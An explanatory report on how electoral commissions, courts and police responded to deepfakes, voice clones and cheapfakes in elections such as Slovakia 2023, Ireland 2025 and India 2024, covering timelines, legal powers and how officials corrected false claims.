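# How electoral authorities responded to synthetic media in the 2024 election year

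## Synthetic media, electoral authorities and the fears of early 2024

Synthetic media are audio recordings, videos or images made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). By 2024 the tools for making them were cheap and simple enough for almost anyone to use. The electoral calendar was also unusually full, with 72 countries holding national or local polls that year, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of the world's laws on false information (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026). Much of the work of dealing with fakes fell to electoral authorities, the public bodies that run, regulate or judge elections, such as commissions, electoral courts and state election offices. They warned voters, wrote rules for parties, had posts deleted, pursued the people who made fakes, monitored the internet and negotiated with platform companies. Few could do all of this. Their legal powers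 differ widely between countries, and some fakes are far easier for an official to refute than others.

### Deepfakes, voice clones and cheapfakes

A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, for instance, a three-minute video showed former president Suharto, who had been dead for sixteen years, reminding voters how much their votes mattered. The video had more than 4.7 million views on X, according to *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Soon and Quek, 2024).

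A voice clone is AI speech that imitates a particular person's voice. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary.

A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing down, miscaptioning or staging material. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), and they also count lookalikes and footage of one event passed off as another. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an Indian example in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi had said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win, and an editor removed the word "not".

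Usage outside these definitions is loose. The civil society alliance CIVICUS, in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, uses "deepfake" as another name for synthetic media. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act is wider in one way and narrower in another. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "deep fake" must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and it must be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A fabricated photograph of a polling station on fire would meet that test even though it shows nobody in particular, but a cartoon of a candidate would not.

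Politicians often use synthetic media openly. Prabowo Subianto, a former general who won the Indonesian presidency in 2024, campaigned with AI-generated cartoon avatars that made him look likable. Other politicians have used AI to translate their speeches into languages they do not speak. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them to voters who knew it was a clone. Kapoor and Narayanan class such uses, along with parody, as non-deceptive, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they examined.

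Besides intent, fakes can differ in realism and in whether they flatter or attack their subject. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses these two criteria to define four types: the realistic attack ("darkfake"), the realistic compliment ("glowfake"), the unrealistic attack ("foefake") and the unrealistic tribute ("fanfake"). Most people picture the realistic attack when they hear the word "deepfake". The realistic compliment is awkward for rule-makers because a candidate's own campaign may publish it and the candidate has no reason to complain. Suharto's video is also awkward because it looked real, yet few viewers can have believed that he recorded it.

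A ban on all synthetic media in campaigns is easy to apply, but it also prohibits translation and satire. A ban on only deceptive synthetic media allows these, but officials must then judge what the maker meant and what viewers would think, usually in a hurry. Neither rule covers edits made without AI, such as the removal of "not" from Gandhi's words. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that deception does not require AI. They estimated what it would have cost to produce each of their 39 deceptive cases without it, for example by using a video editor or voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

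### From making to vote

A fake must go through six steps to change an election: someone makes it, someone posts it, it spreads, voters see it, some of them believe it, and that belief changes how or whether they vote. An authority can intervene at every step, using different tools at each.

| Step | What an authority can do |
|---|---|
| Making | Bind parties and candidates to rules; pursue makers afterwards to deter others |
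| Posting | Forbid deepfakes in the weeks before the vote |
| Spread | Monitor platforms; order or request removal |
| Viewing | Require a label, a notice that AI made or altered the content |
| Belief | Warn that a recording is false; prebunk, that is, tell people about a false claim or a trick before they meet it |
| Vote | Give voters correct information on when, where and how to vote |

Making synthetic media is the cheapest step and the hardest to police. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who produced the Biden clone said it took him 20 minutes and $1. Rules work on parties and candidates because they have a registration or a seat to lose, but are much less effective against an anonymous account or someone abroad.

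Most fakes fail because they don't spread or get seen. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that attention is the main bottleneck, since voters already have more messages than they can take in and a fake that nobody sees does nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan make the related point that AI has made false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. Consistent with this, *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the deepfakes came from accounts with little visibility and reached small audiences. It identified the danger as a small number of targeted fabrications credible enough for people to take as evidence. If that holds elsewhere, an authority gains far more from catching one clip that is about to spread widely than from deleting hundreds that no one has watched.

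Some fakes bypass the platforms. The New Hampshire message went straight to people's phones, so there was no post to take down. Encrypted messaging groups pose much the same problem.

Countermeasures aimed at how people form beliefs are easy to use but weak. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) divided AI-written propaganda into four stages (building a model, getting access to it, disseminating its output and forming beliefs) and rated possible countermeasures for feasibility and impact. Its two extreme cases were removing all AI-written text from the internet, which would solve the problem completely but is impossible, and warning people about it, which is quite feasible but does far less. The paper covered text, which is especially hard to detect as AI-generated, but election officials faced a similar trade-off with audio and video.

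Believing a piece of synthetic media may not change how someone votes. Simon and Altay cite decades of research in which campaign messages shifted few voters, and Kapoor and Narayanan add that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

### Two kinds of falsehood

A procedural falsehood is a false claim about how, when or whether to vote, or about who is standing. *Navigating the Limits* (Parenteau, 2025) distinguishes "procedural" disinformation from the much more common "partisan" kind, which aims to change voters' minds about candidates. Its procedural examples include false opening hours for polling stations, false lists of the documents voters must bring, and a 2019 rumour in Tunisia that the presidential candidate Salma Elloumi had withdrawn in favour of a rival.

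The electoral authority typically sets the opening hours and holds the list of candidates, so it can check a false claim about either against its records and publish the correct fact within minutes, without taking sides. Parenteau notes that most electoral bodies already have the job of controlling factual information about voting.

A false statement attributed to a candidate is harder to check, because no official record exists of everything a candidate has said in private. Somebody has to ask the candidate, who will deny a damaging recording whether or not it is genuine, then look for an original from which the fake was cut and send the file to forensic analysts, who may only be able to give a probability. Automatic detection has been unreliable. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) reports that the winning entry of 2020 in Facebook's contest for detection software missed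 more than a third of the deepfakes in the test.

People can mistake real recordings for fakes as well as fakes for real ones. In Gabon in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup after a video of President Ali Bongo, long absent from public view, looked fake to many people. He later confirmed that it was real. This uncertainty also creates what scholars call the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. An electoral authority that declares a recording real or fake also helps one candidate or hurts another. Parenteau counts the duty of impartiality among the main reasons electoral bodies do so little about disinformation.

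How realistic a fake is does not determine what kind of falsehood it carries. The Biden clone was a sophisticated imitation, but its message was about whether to vote. Even before anyone knew who had made the call, officials could tell New Hampshire's voters that they were free to take part in the primary. A deepfake of a candidate announcing her withdrawal would be just as easy to refute using the candidate list. British Columbia has extended this logic slightly by banning, since 2023, false statements about a candidate's citizenship or profession, which can also be looked up.

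The distinction fails when the target is the electoral authority itself. During Brazil's 2018 election, posts on X suggested that hackers had broken into the electronic ballot boxes. Parenteau classes this claim as procedural, and the electoral court held the relevant records, but a voter who believes the claim has no reason to trust those records.

### Who can order what

Few electoral authorities have an explicit mandate to regulate speech. *Elections in the Age of Information Laws* (Leaver, 2026), written for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, finds that many have instead inferred one from their general duty to hold free and fair elections. Leaver considers the resulting vagueness a risk because it invites pressure on officials to exceed their remit. Where legislatures have defined powers explicitly, they have favoured punishment. Of the 409 laws, policies and proposals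 on false or harmful information that Abbas and colleagues coded, 70% provide for fines and 59% for prison, while 41% include a power to require removal and 25% authorise a body to determine what is true. These percentages cover measures on every subject, from public health to terrorism. The number addressing elections roughly doubled, from 30 at the end of 2023 to 62 at the end of 2024.

Commissions that can have content removed hold the most direct power. South Korea amended its election law to ban deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before a vote, with exceptions for encouraging turnout and for parties' internal business. Its National Election Commission searches for breaches and orders platforms to delete them. Platforms must comply with these orders, whereas many other authorities can only send requests, which are not binding. This process is fast, but the same administrative body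 finds the offence and rules on it, so much depends on the commission's independence and on the chance of a quick appeal.

Judges make the decisions in an electoral court. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court is an extreme case because it also organises the elections and writes the detailed rules for them. Before the 2022 election it gave itself power to order the rapid removal of false electoral content, suspend accounts and punish candidates, and for 2024 it added a ban on deepfakes. Having judges make these decisions has not settled the argument over their legitimacy. Leaver cites the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who found that Brazilian judges had removed many posts and blocked profiles on their own initiative after an election, at times through confidential decisions. Confidentiality makes such orders difficult for the affected users to contest.

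The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission is one of the weaker authorities. It registers parties and regulates donations and spending, while local returning officers run the polls, and it cannot make a platform delete a lie about a candidate. Bodies like this can publish information, advise and refer cases to the police. Australia's commission, for example, keeps a public register of prominent false claims about the voting process. They can also ask for more power, though governments may be slow to respond. In 2020 the head of British Columbia's electoral agency recommended regulating social media platforms, and by Parenteau's account the province had still not acted.

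The United States has no national authority that runs elections; states and counties do. The Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance rules for federal races. The Federal Communications Commission had jurisdiction over the Biden call because it oversees telephone networks. Most rules on deepfakes come from state legislatures. Constitutional protections for speech make outright bans hard to defend, so states usually compromise with narrower laws. California's law, in force from 2020, covered deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, required proof of "actual malice", and exempted news outlets that clearly disclosed doubts about a clip's authenticity.

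### What people expected of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which surveys leaders in business and politics, named false information as the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying it. Simon and Altay cite a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, and another in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Talk of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" appeared in headlines and on conference panels. A faked audio clip that had circulated just before Slovakia's September 2023 election made these fears seem more credible.

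Some researchers expected much less. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow, and Simon and Altay were also among the early sceptics. Nearly the same alarm before the 2020 American election gave them a precedent. Senator Marco Rubio had compared a realistic fake video to aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons as a means of threatening the country, and the congressman Adam Schiff had spoken of a "nightmarish" scenario. The security firm Nisos was almost alone in correctly forecasting that deepfakes would not be widely used in disinformation campaigns.

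That precedent can be interpreted in more than one way. Meneses argues that the warnings of 2018 to 2020 helped to prevent the harm by pushing platforms to adopt policies, legislators to pass laws and the public to grow more suspicious. If so, the quiet election is not evidence that the alarm was foolish. But he also reports a simpler explanation, that deepfakes were then expensive and difficult to make, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. One election is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations. By early 2024, most of the expense and difficulty had gone.

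## Warning voters that a recording is false

Any electoral authority can tell voters that a recording is false, even if it cannot make a platform delete it, but doing so quickly is difficult. While people share the recording, officials have to notice it, verify that it is fake, agree on accurate and lawful wording, publish the warning, and get it to the people who came across the recording, many of whom follow no official account.

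The best-documented case of this kind occurred in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, and officials elsewhere had it in mind as they prepared for 2024. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) quotes a Lithuanian politician who was sure that something similar would appear in his country, and a Czech interior ministry official who considered timely public warnings a key measure. In WIRED's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023), Jakub Śliż, who runs a Polish fact-checking group, admitted that it had no concrete plan for fake audio in the last hours of a campaign.

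### The Slovak clip

Two days before Slovakia voted on Saturday 30 September, a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate. It showed one still photograph of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and one of Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, with subtitles and a poor-quality soundtrack. Clones of their voices discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone tracing the money. The two had never had such a conversation.

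In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced the clip to the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president with pro-Russian views. Harabin had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest source identified. Three hours later Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on his two Facebook accounts, where it reached its largest audience. He later said that he receives about 300 messages and posts what he likes.

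IPI, the International Press Institute, has published a timeline of the day that mostly agrees with this account.

| Time in Bratislava | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 10:43 | A Russian state news agency reports a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence chief that the United States is interfering in the election |
| 12:05 | Harabin posts the clip on Telegram |
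| 15:05 | Marček posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short denial |
| 16:41 | The police publish a general warning |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |
| 22:47 | Denník N posts a longer denial with a statement from the interior ministry |

The sources conflict on some of these times. IPI times the Russian report at both 9:43 and 10:43. The agency's own time was 11:43 in Moscow, which was one hour ahead of Bratislava in September, so 10:43 is right. The Dial reports that the intelligence chief spoke two hours after Harabin's post, but the news agency's report shows that he spoke before the post. His accusation resembled the one in the clip, and Slovak officials suspected a connection but could not prove it. Kőváry Sólymos puts the police warning an hour after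 Marček's post, but the gap was 96 minutes according to IPI's times.

It is less clear when the media regulator acted. The Dial reports that the Council for Media Services concluded that the clip was a forgery and contacted Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok "roughly three hours later", but does not make clear which event this followed. Three hours after Harabin's post would be about 15:00, when the clip was only just arriving on Facebook, and three hours after Marček's would be about 18:00. The Dial also reports that TikTok acted in the early afternoon, but according to IPI's timeline the clip reached TikTok only around 16:00. The reported order in which the platforms acted, with TikTok first and Meta by late evening, is more credible than the reported times.

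### Where the hours went

Nobody in authority seems to have acted on the clip during its first three hours, when it was on Telegram. Telegram had no search function for video. Facebook's monitoring tools worked by keyword and did not cover personal profiles, where the clip mostly spread. Meta alerted neither Tódová, who heard about the clip from a Facebook user, nor AFP, which heard about it from contacts among disinformation experts.

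Verifying a recording could take minutes or hours. Tódová knew at once that she had never said those words, and her newspaper published a denial 38 minutes after she received the link. AFP needed six hours. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio, so he consulted specialists and listed the passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. A day earlier, the Slovak fact-checking group Demagog had checked a clip in which a clone of Šimečka's voice promised to double the price of beer. Its staff traced the clip to an anonymous Instagram account, telephoned experts and ran the audio through a commercial classifier, which took a few hours. Šimečka had already called the clip a fake, but Demagog's Veronika Hincová Frankovská told WIRED that fact-checkers can't rely only on what politicians say.

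Detection software would not have helped much with persuasion either. Śliż pointed out that such tools give a probability without a reason, and he did not know how to explain to an audience that a clip was 87 percent AI-generated.

The correction then had to reach the people who had heard the clip. Barca counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them through Marček's posts, and another 30,000 for one Instagram post. Harabin's Telegram post had over 13,000. The Dial reported the Facebook and Instagram views as numbers of people, which overstates the measured audience because one person can view a clip several times. Even if every Facebook view had come from a different person, those viewers would have been about 3% of the country's 3.5 million Facebook users. But the count leaves out chain emails and closed groups, and no one has separated the views before the first denial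 from those after it.

Accounts differ on what Meta did. Kőváry Sólymos reports that platforms blocked or deleted posts after the regulator contacted them, and The Dial reports that Meta had blocked them by late evening. Yet Marček's post was still on Facebook weeks later, with a fact-checkers' label. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company labels such posts and shows them to fewer people. Its manipulated media policy at the time covered only faked video, and only the sound in this clip was faked. So the post with the biggest audience got a label about seven hours after it appeared, and only other copies seem to have been deleted.

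Slovak officials disagreed with the platforms about whether this was good enough. Daniel Milo, who headed the interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, thought the state had reacted well. But according to Agence Europe's *DSA, Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* (2023), his centre's report on the election called the companies' responses slow, ineffective and inadequate. In one example, people reported a video to Meta 48 times, and Meta dealt with barely more than half of the reports. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's Smer party, although De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that the clip was the reason.

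### Electoral silence in practice

Slovak law bans campaigning and opinion polls for 48 hours before a vote, and this electoral silence had already begun when the clip appeared. The Dial reports that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the deepfake, and that authorities could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police were even less specific, advising the public on Facebook to beware of fake videos and recordings made with artificial intelligence. Someone who had just heard Šimečka's voice discussing vote-buying could not tell whether the police meant that recording, the one about beer, or another.

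Despite the silence, Denník N called the clip a hoax in the middle of the afternoon, and AFP published a full analysis that evening. Šimečka dismissed it on X as a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense", as translated in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). By 22:47 even the interior ministry had commented through Denník N. But the rule made the official warning less clear while the clip was spreading and, in WIRED's assessment, made wide debunking difficult.

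De Nadal and Jančárik describe the silence period as a remnant of the era of legacy media. When newspapers and broadcasters supplied nearly all election news, a ban on late coverage also kept late accusations out of circulation. The ban now has the greatest effect on people who would answer such accusations, because it doesn't restrain a hidden Telegram account, and Harabin and Marček both shared the clip despite it.

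Legislators could keep the pre-election silence but exempt official corrections. It's hard to see who would object to correcting a false claim about polling hours. The Slovak clip would have been harder, because the police would have been clearing one party leader by name two days before a close vote. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and in one survey 54% of voters feared fraud. Many of them might have seen an explicit police statement as help for a favoured candidate. That is a reason to have corrections issued by a body with some claim to independence, such as a media regulator or electoral commission, and to settle their wording before the campaign.

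### Fakes that announce a withdrawal or a boycott

Several later fakes had candidates announcing that they were standing down, a claim that officials can check against their own list.

Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024. Aman, writing for the Bangladeshi fact-checking site Dismislab, found that AI-generated falsehoods were not widespread in the campaign, with the exception of deepfakes that showed two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, announcing their withdrawal and asking voters to support someone else. The caption on the Nigar video claimed that she had withdrawn on the prime minister's orders, according to The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook*. The Indian fact-checkers at BOOM date both videos to the eve of the vote. Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* reports that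 the Nigar video went viral on the morning of polling day and confused many voters. Both accounts may be right if someone posted it overnight. Nigar won her seat. Begum lost hers by fewer than 3,000 votes, and it is not known how many votes she lost because of the video.

Dismislab examined the Nigar video on polling day and concluded that AI had produced it, a correction that the Bangladeshi press repeated. Article 16 of Bangladesh's election law, quoted in The Financial Express' *27 candidates withdraw candidature from 20 constituencies in Dhaka*, lets a candidate withdraw only by signed written notice, delivered to the returning officer on or before a set day. A video on the eve of the vote meets none of those conditions, so the returning officer could have refuted it without examining it.

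Candidates do sometimes stand aside informally, though, which makes the fakes believable. Rahman, also at Dismislab, describes a case from Bangladesh's 2026 election. In one constituency the party Jamaat backed an ally's candidate, Jubairul Hasan Arif, but its own candidate had failed to withdraw his nomination. Posts then claimed that Arif had pulled out, and he had to call a press conference to deny it. Elsewhere, an AI-generated video falsely showed an independent candidate stepping aside for a rival, and he responded with videos of his own. Because a candidate can stop seeking votes while his name stays on the returning officer's list, only he can confirm that he is still running.

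Pakistan's election commission faced the same limit in February 2024. Shortly before the vote, a recording circulated in which the voice of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, called on his supporters to boycott the election. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, disowned the recording. The commission could confirm that the election was going ahead and who was standing, but only the party could confirm whether it wanted its supporters to vote. Proving that the message was made with AI would not have shown whether Khan had authorised it, because in December 2023 the party had published a speech in a clone of his voice with his approval.

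### Ireland, October 2025

The most convincing fake withdrawal appeared in Ireland, in the week of the presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025. A Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted what looked like a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An imitation of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. A deepfake of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". An imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

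Ireland's Electoral Commission had already arranged what its chief executive, Art O'Leary, called whitelist channels, through which the platforms give its reports priority. He told the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians* that a colleague spotted the video late on the Tuesday, that the commission reported it before midnight, and that Meta had suspended the account by the time he got up at four. The commission could only ask Meta to act, because its powers to order removals and corrections are in a part of its legislation that, as the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide* noted, was not yet in force.

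Accounts differ on how fast this was, and they cannot all be right. O'Leary later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video was online for almost 12 hours and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after a call from another newspaper. If the video went up late on Tuesday and was gone by four in the morning, it lasted a few hours. If it lasted 12, either it went up on Tuesday afternoon and the commission took hours to find it, or it was still up well into Wednesday morning. In every version the account disappeared within about half a day, which is much better than Slovakia managed.

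The size of the audience is also uncertain. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, but The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 views on Facebook. The larger number may cover the account's whole series of fake bulletins, including one announcing that 56% of the ballots coming in were spoilt.

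The video stayed on X with a "manipulated media" label after its removal from Facebook. The YouTube channel behind the videos was still up on Wednesday morning, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. The country's media regulator asked Meta what it had done and reminded it of its duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but regarded requests for removal as outside its role.

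The advice to voters that RTÉ quoted from the commission was general, urging them to be cautious and to ask questions such as "Who is telling me this?" Connolly herself made the specific correction, saying, "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland." The commission was well placed to add that her name was on the ballot paper and that polling was on Friday. Her own word mattered as well, because another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had withdrawn earlier that month. He stopped campaigning too late to come off the ballot, and about 100,000 people voted for him anyway.

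### Correcting the claim without settling how someone made it

The Irish videos also show that knowing a video is AI-generated helps little. The account had "AI" in its name. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told RTÉ that its YouTube videos carried a notice that they were synthetic. The videos had no such notice on Facebook, where some commenters still seemed to believe them. Such a label describes how someone made a video but leaves open whether the news in it is true, since broadcasters could use AI presenters to read accurate bulletins.

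American officials had dealt with the opposite case a year earlier, when staged videos spread falsehoods without depending on AI. On 24 October 2024 a video spread that appeared to show someone opening postal ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those marked for Donald Trump. The county's board of elections declared it fake the same day because the envelopes and other materials were plainly not the ones it used. The next day the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attributed the video to Russian actors in a joint statement.

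The same sequence followed twice more. On 31 October Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said that a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting several times was false, and the three agencies blamed Russia for it the next day. On 4 November the agencies also blamed Russia for a faked interview about electoral fraud in Arizona, after the state's secretary of state had refuted it.

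Each time, the office that held the records checked the claim, and agencies with intelligence sources investigated its origin. This division saves time. Bucks County needed to know only what its own envelopes looked like. If the board had waited to learn who made the video, or whether software had generated any of it, the correction would have come at least a day later. After the Biden call, New Hampshire's officials had also corrected the claim before establishing its origin.

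The Slovak police had no such records, but they could have warned voters without proving that AI was involved. Both supposed speakers denied that the conversation had taken place, the clip had no known origin beyond a hidden account, and the subtitled audio came with still photographs instead of footage. An authority can publish those facts within an hour, say that it has found no evidence that the recording is genuine, and leave the forensic verdict for later. This warning is weaker than calling the recording false, but it is accurate, and Slovak voters could have had it by late afternoon.

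### Whether a correction spreads the fake

Telling the whole country about a fake may introduce it to people who would never have heard it. The worry is reasonable, since most deepfakes reach far fewer people than the evening news. Patrick O'Donovan, Ireland's media minister, complained in RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation* that a "total non-story" can go around WhatsApp groups until its target is out defending it. A voter who learns that a recording of Šimečka buying votes is fake has still heard his name linked to vote-buying.

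A correction can spread a falsehood to people who had not heard it, and this risk depends on how much of the falsehood the correction has to repeat. "Connolly is on the ballot and the vote is on Friday" repeats nothing from the fake and is useful even to someone who never saw it, so officials have little to lose by correcting a procedural falsehood early. A correction about a candidate's alleged words has to mention the allegation. If only a few hundred people have watched the clip, a private report to the platform is probably better. In most experiments, people who read a correction believe the falsehood less afterwards.

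Officials who wait until a fake has spread widely enough to warrant a reply may not be able to tell when it has. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook's pages, public groups and verified profiles for posts about the Slovak clip from the last week of September 2023 and found only about 20, eight of which debunked it. But the clip had over 100,000 views, mostly through personal profiles, which the search did not cover.

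Platforms can narrow the audience for a correction by attaching it to the fake, so that only people who encounter the fake see it. AFP's flag on Facebook, which linked to its article, worked this way. In principle this is the best answer to the objection, but the flag did nothing for people who had heard the clip that afternoon or received it by email. Platforms also use the method unevenly. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, found no corrective information on Meta's services, YouTube or LinkedIn in the run-up to the Irish vote. They reported six posts to Meta that spread variants of an invented quotation from a High Court judge, and supplied a fact-check by Meta's own Irish partner, but Meta repeatedly declined to act.

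A vague warning avoids repeating the fake, but it alerts voters to fakes without identifying which recordings to distrust. Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat observed that people already reject genuine material as AI without proof. Śliż saw this in Poland that same autumn, when X users suggested that someone had used AI to enlarge the crowd in videos of an opposition march. An unspecific police notice gives such claims some official backing, much more than a notice that identifies one clip and states what is wrong with it.

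## Rules for parties that make synthetic media: India and Indonesia

The Slovak and Irish fakes came from accounts with hidden owners, so officials could do little beyond refuting them and asking platforms for help. In India and Indonesia, political parties, which can lose their registration, published synthetic media under their own names in 2024. India's Election Commission issued a rule for parties only after voting had begun, and the rule required offenders only to delete the post and warn the person responsible. Indonesia had a law against attacking opponents, but it was of little use against videos that flattered a candidate or recreated a dead president.

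### Fakes and arrests in India

In the spring of 2024 India elected the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, in seven phases. The main contest was between Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and Congress, the largest opposition party. Firstpost's *EC cracks whip on deepfakes amid Lok Sabha polls* (2024) describes the deepfakes that went viral in the first weeks, including two fake endorsements of Congress. In one, the film star Ranveer Singh criticised Modi, next to the Congress symbol and a call to vote for the party. In the other, the actor Aamir Khan seemed to back Congress by talking about good and bad "guarantees".

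The clip with the most serious consequences showed Amit Shah, the home minister, apparently announcing cuts to India's quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Shah posted his original speech beside the fake and blamed Congress without offering evidence. The clip was an altered version of a real speech and seems to have been a cheapfake, though press reports called it a deepfake.

Police arrested at least nine people for circulating it, six of them from Congress social media teams. The most senior was Arun Reddy, a national social media coordinator for the party, who was placed in custody for three days. Police in Mumbai opened a case against the account of Congress's youth wing in Maharashtra and 16 people after a BJP functionary complained.

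A second case involved a clip in which Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, seemed to criticise Modi for neglecting the families of people killed in a 2019 militant attack. Fact-checkers found that someone had assembled it from different parts of one genuine clip, but the state police called it an AI-generated deepfake and arrested Shyam Gupta, whose post had a little over 3,000 views and 11 likes. The charges, forgery and promoting enmity, can carry up to seven years in prison.

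The police who pursued these clips often answered to the politician in them. Shah's ministry controls the Delhi police, who arrested Reddy, and Adityanath heads the government of Uttar Pradesh. Kolkata police called a video of Mamata Banerjee, who then led the state, "offensive, malicious and inciting" and ordered two users to delete it. The video resembled a popular one of Modi dancing on a stage. These cases don't prove that the police acted from partisan motives, but they are a reason to have an independent electoral authority deal with such clips, especially the less serious ones.

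Indian parties also used synthetic media openly. In Tamil Nadu the governing party, the DMK, showed a video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praising his son's leadership. Its rival circulated a message in a clone of the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. AI translated Modi's speeches into other Indian languages, and candidates used clones of their own voices to telephone voters and greet them by name. Although the candidate has agreed to such a call, the voter may still believe that the candidate is on the line.

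### A rule in the middle of the voting

The Election Commission's rule grew out of a court case. On 2 May 2024 the Delhi High Court heard a petition from the organisation Lawyers Voice, which wanted guidelines on deepfakes and an order requiring platforms to block deepfakes of candidates and public figures until the results were out. According to NDTV, its counsel argued that the 24 hours the law allowed to act on such content was too long. He also wanted the commission to approve campaign content on social media in advance, as it already did for political advertisements in print and electronic media.

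The judges declined to make policy during an election. They compared advance approval to making politicians ask permission before speaking at a rally, and said that rumours about politicians were old and only the method was new. But they gave the commission until 6 May to decide on the organisation's proposals. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) later described the rule as following the court's "directions", but the judges set only the deadline and left the rule's content to the commission.

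At the hearing, the commission's counsel reported that the fakes of Shah, Singh, Khan and the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi were already offline, that officials had filed criminal complaints, and that the accounts behind the videos no longer worked. So existing law was enough to remove a particular fake and pursue whoever posted it, but it placed no specific duty on the parties.

The commission supplied one on the last permitted day. Its press note, the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), summarises a letter to the parties that relied entirely on existing law:

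- the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the 2021 rules for online platforms made under it
- the Indian Penal Code
- the Representation of the People Acts of 1950 and 1951
- the Model Code of Conduct, the standards of behaviour that apply to parties during elections

Parties were not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video, or information that was "patently false, untrue or misleading". They had to remove any such content within three hours of learning of it and warn the person responsible. They also had to report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. If a platform left the material up, parties could appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which reviews how platforms handle complaints. The same letter also covered other campaign conduct, telling parties not to demean women, use children in campaigns or depict harm to animals.

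The rule covered parties and their representatives. It put no duty on platforms, on the firms that made synthetic media for campaigns, or on supporters who posted from their own accounts. It also came late, after two of the seven phases of voting, although by the petition's count more than 300 constituencies had yet to vote. The fakes of the film stars and of Shah had already circulated.

It is unclear when the three-hour limit starts if a party posts a deepfake itself. According to an Indian Express analysis summarised by Firstpost, some parties were sharing deepfakes from their official accounts, which raised the question of what it could mean for such a post to "come to the notice" of the party that published it. A party could leave a banned post up for three hours if the limit runs from publication, and possibly much longer if it runs from a complaint.

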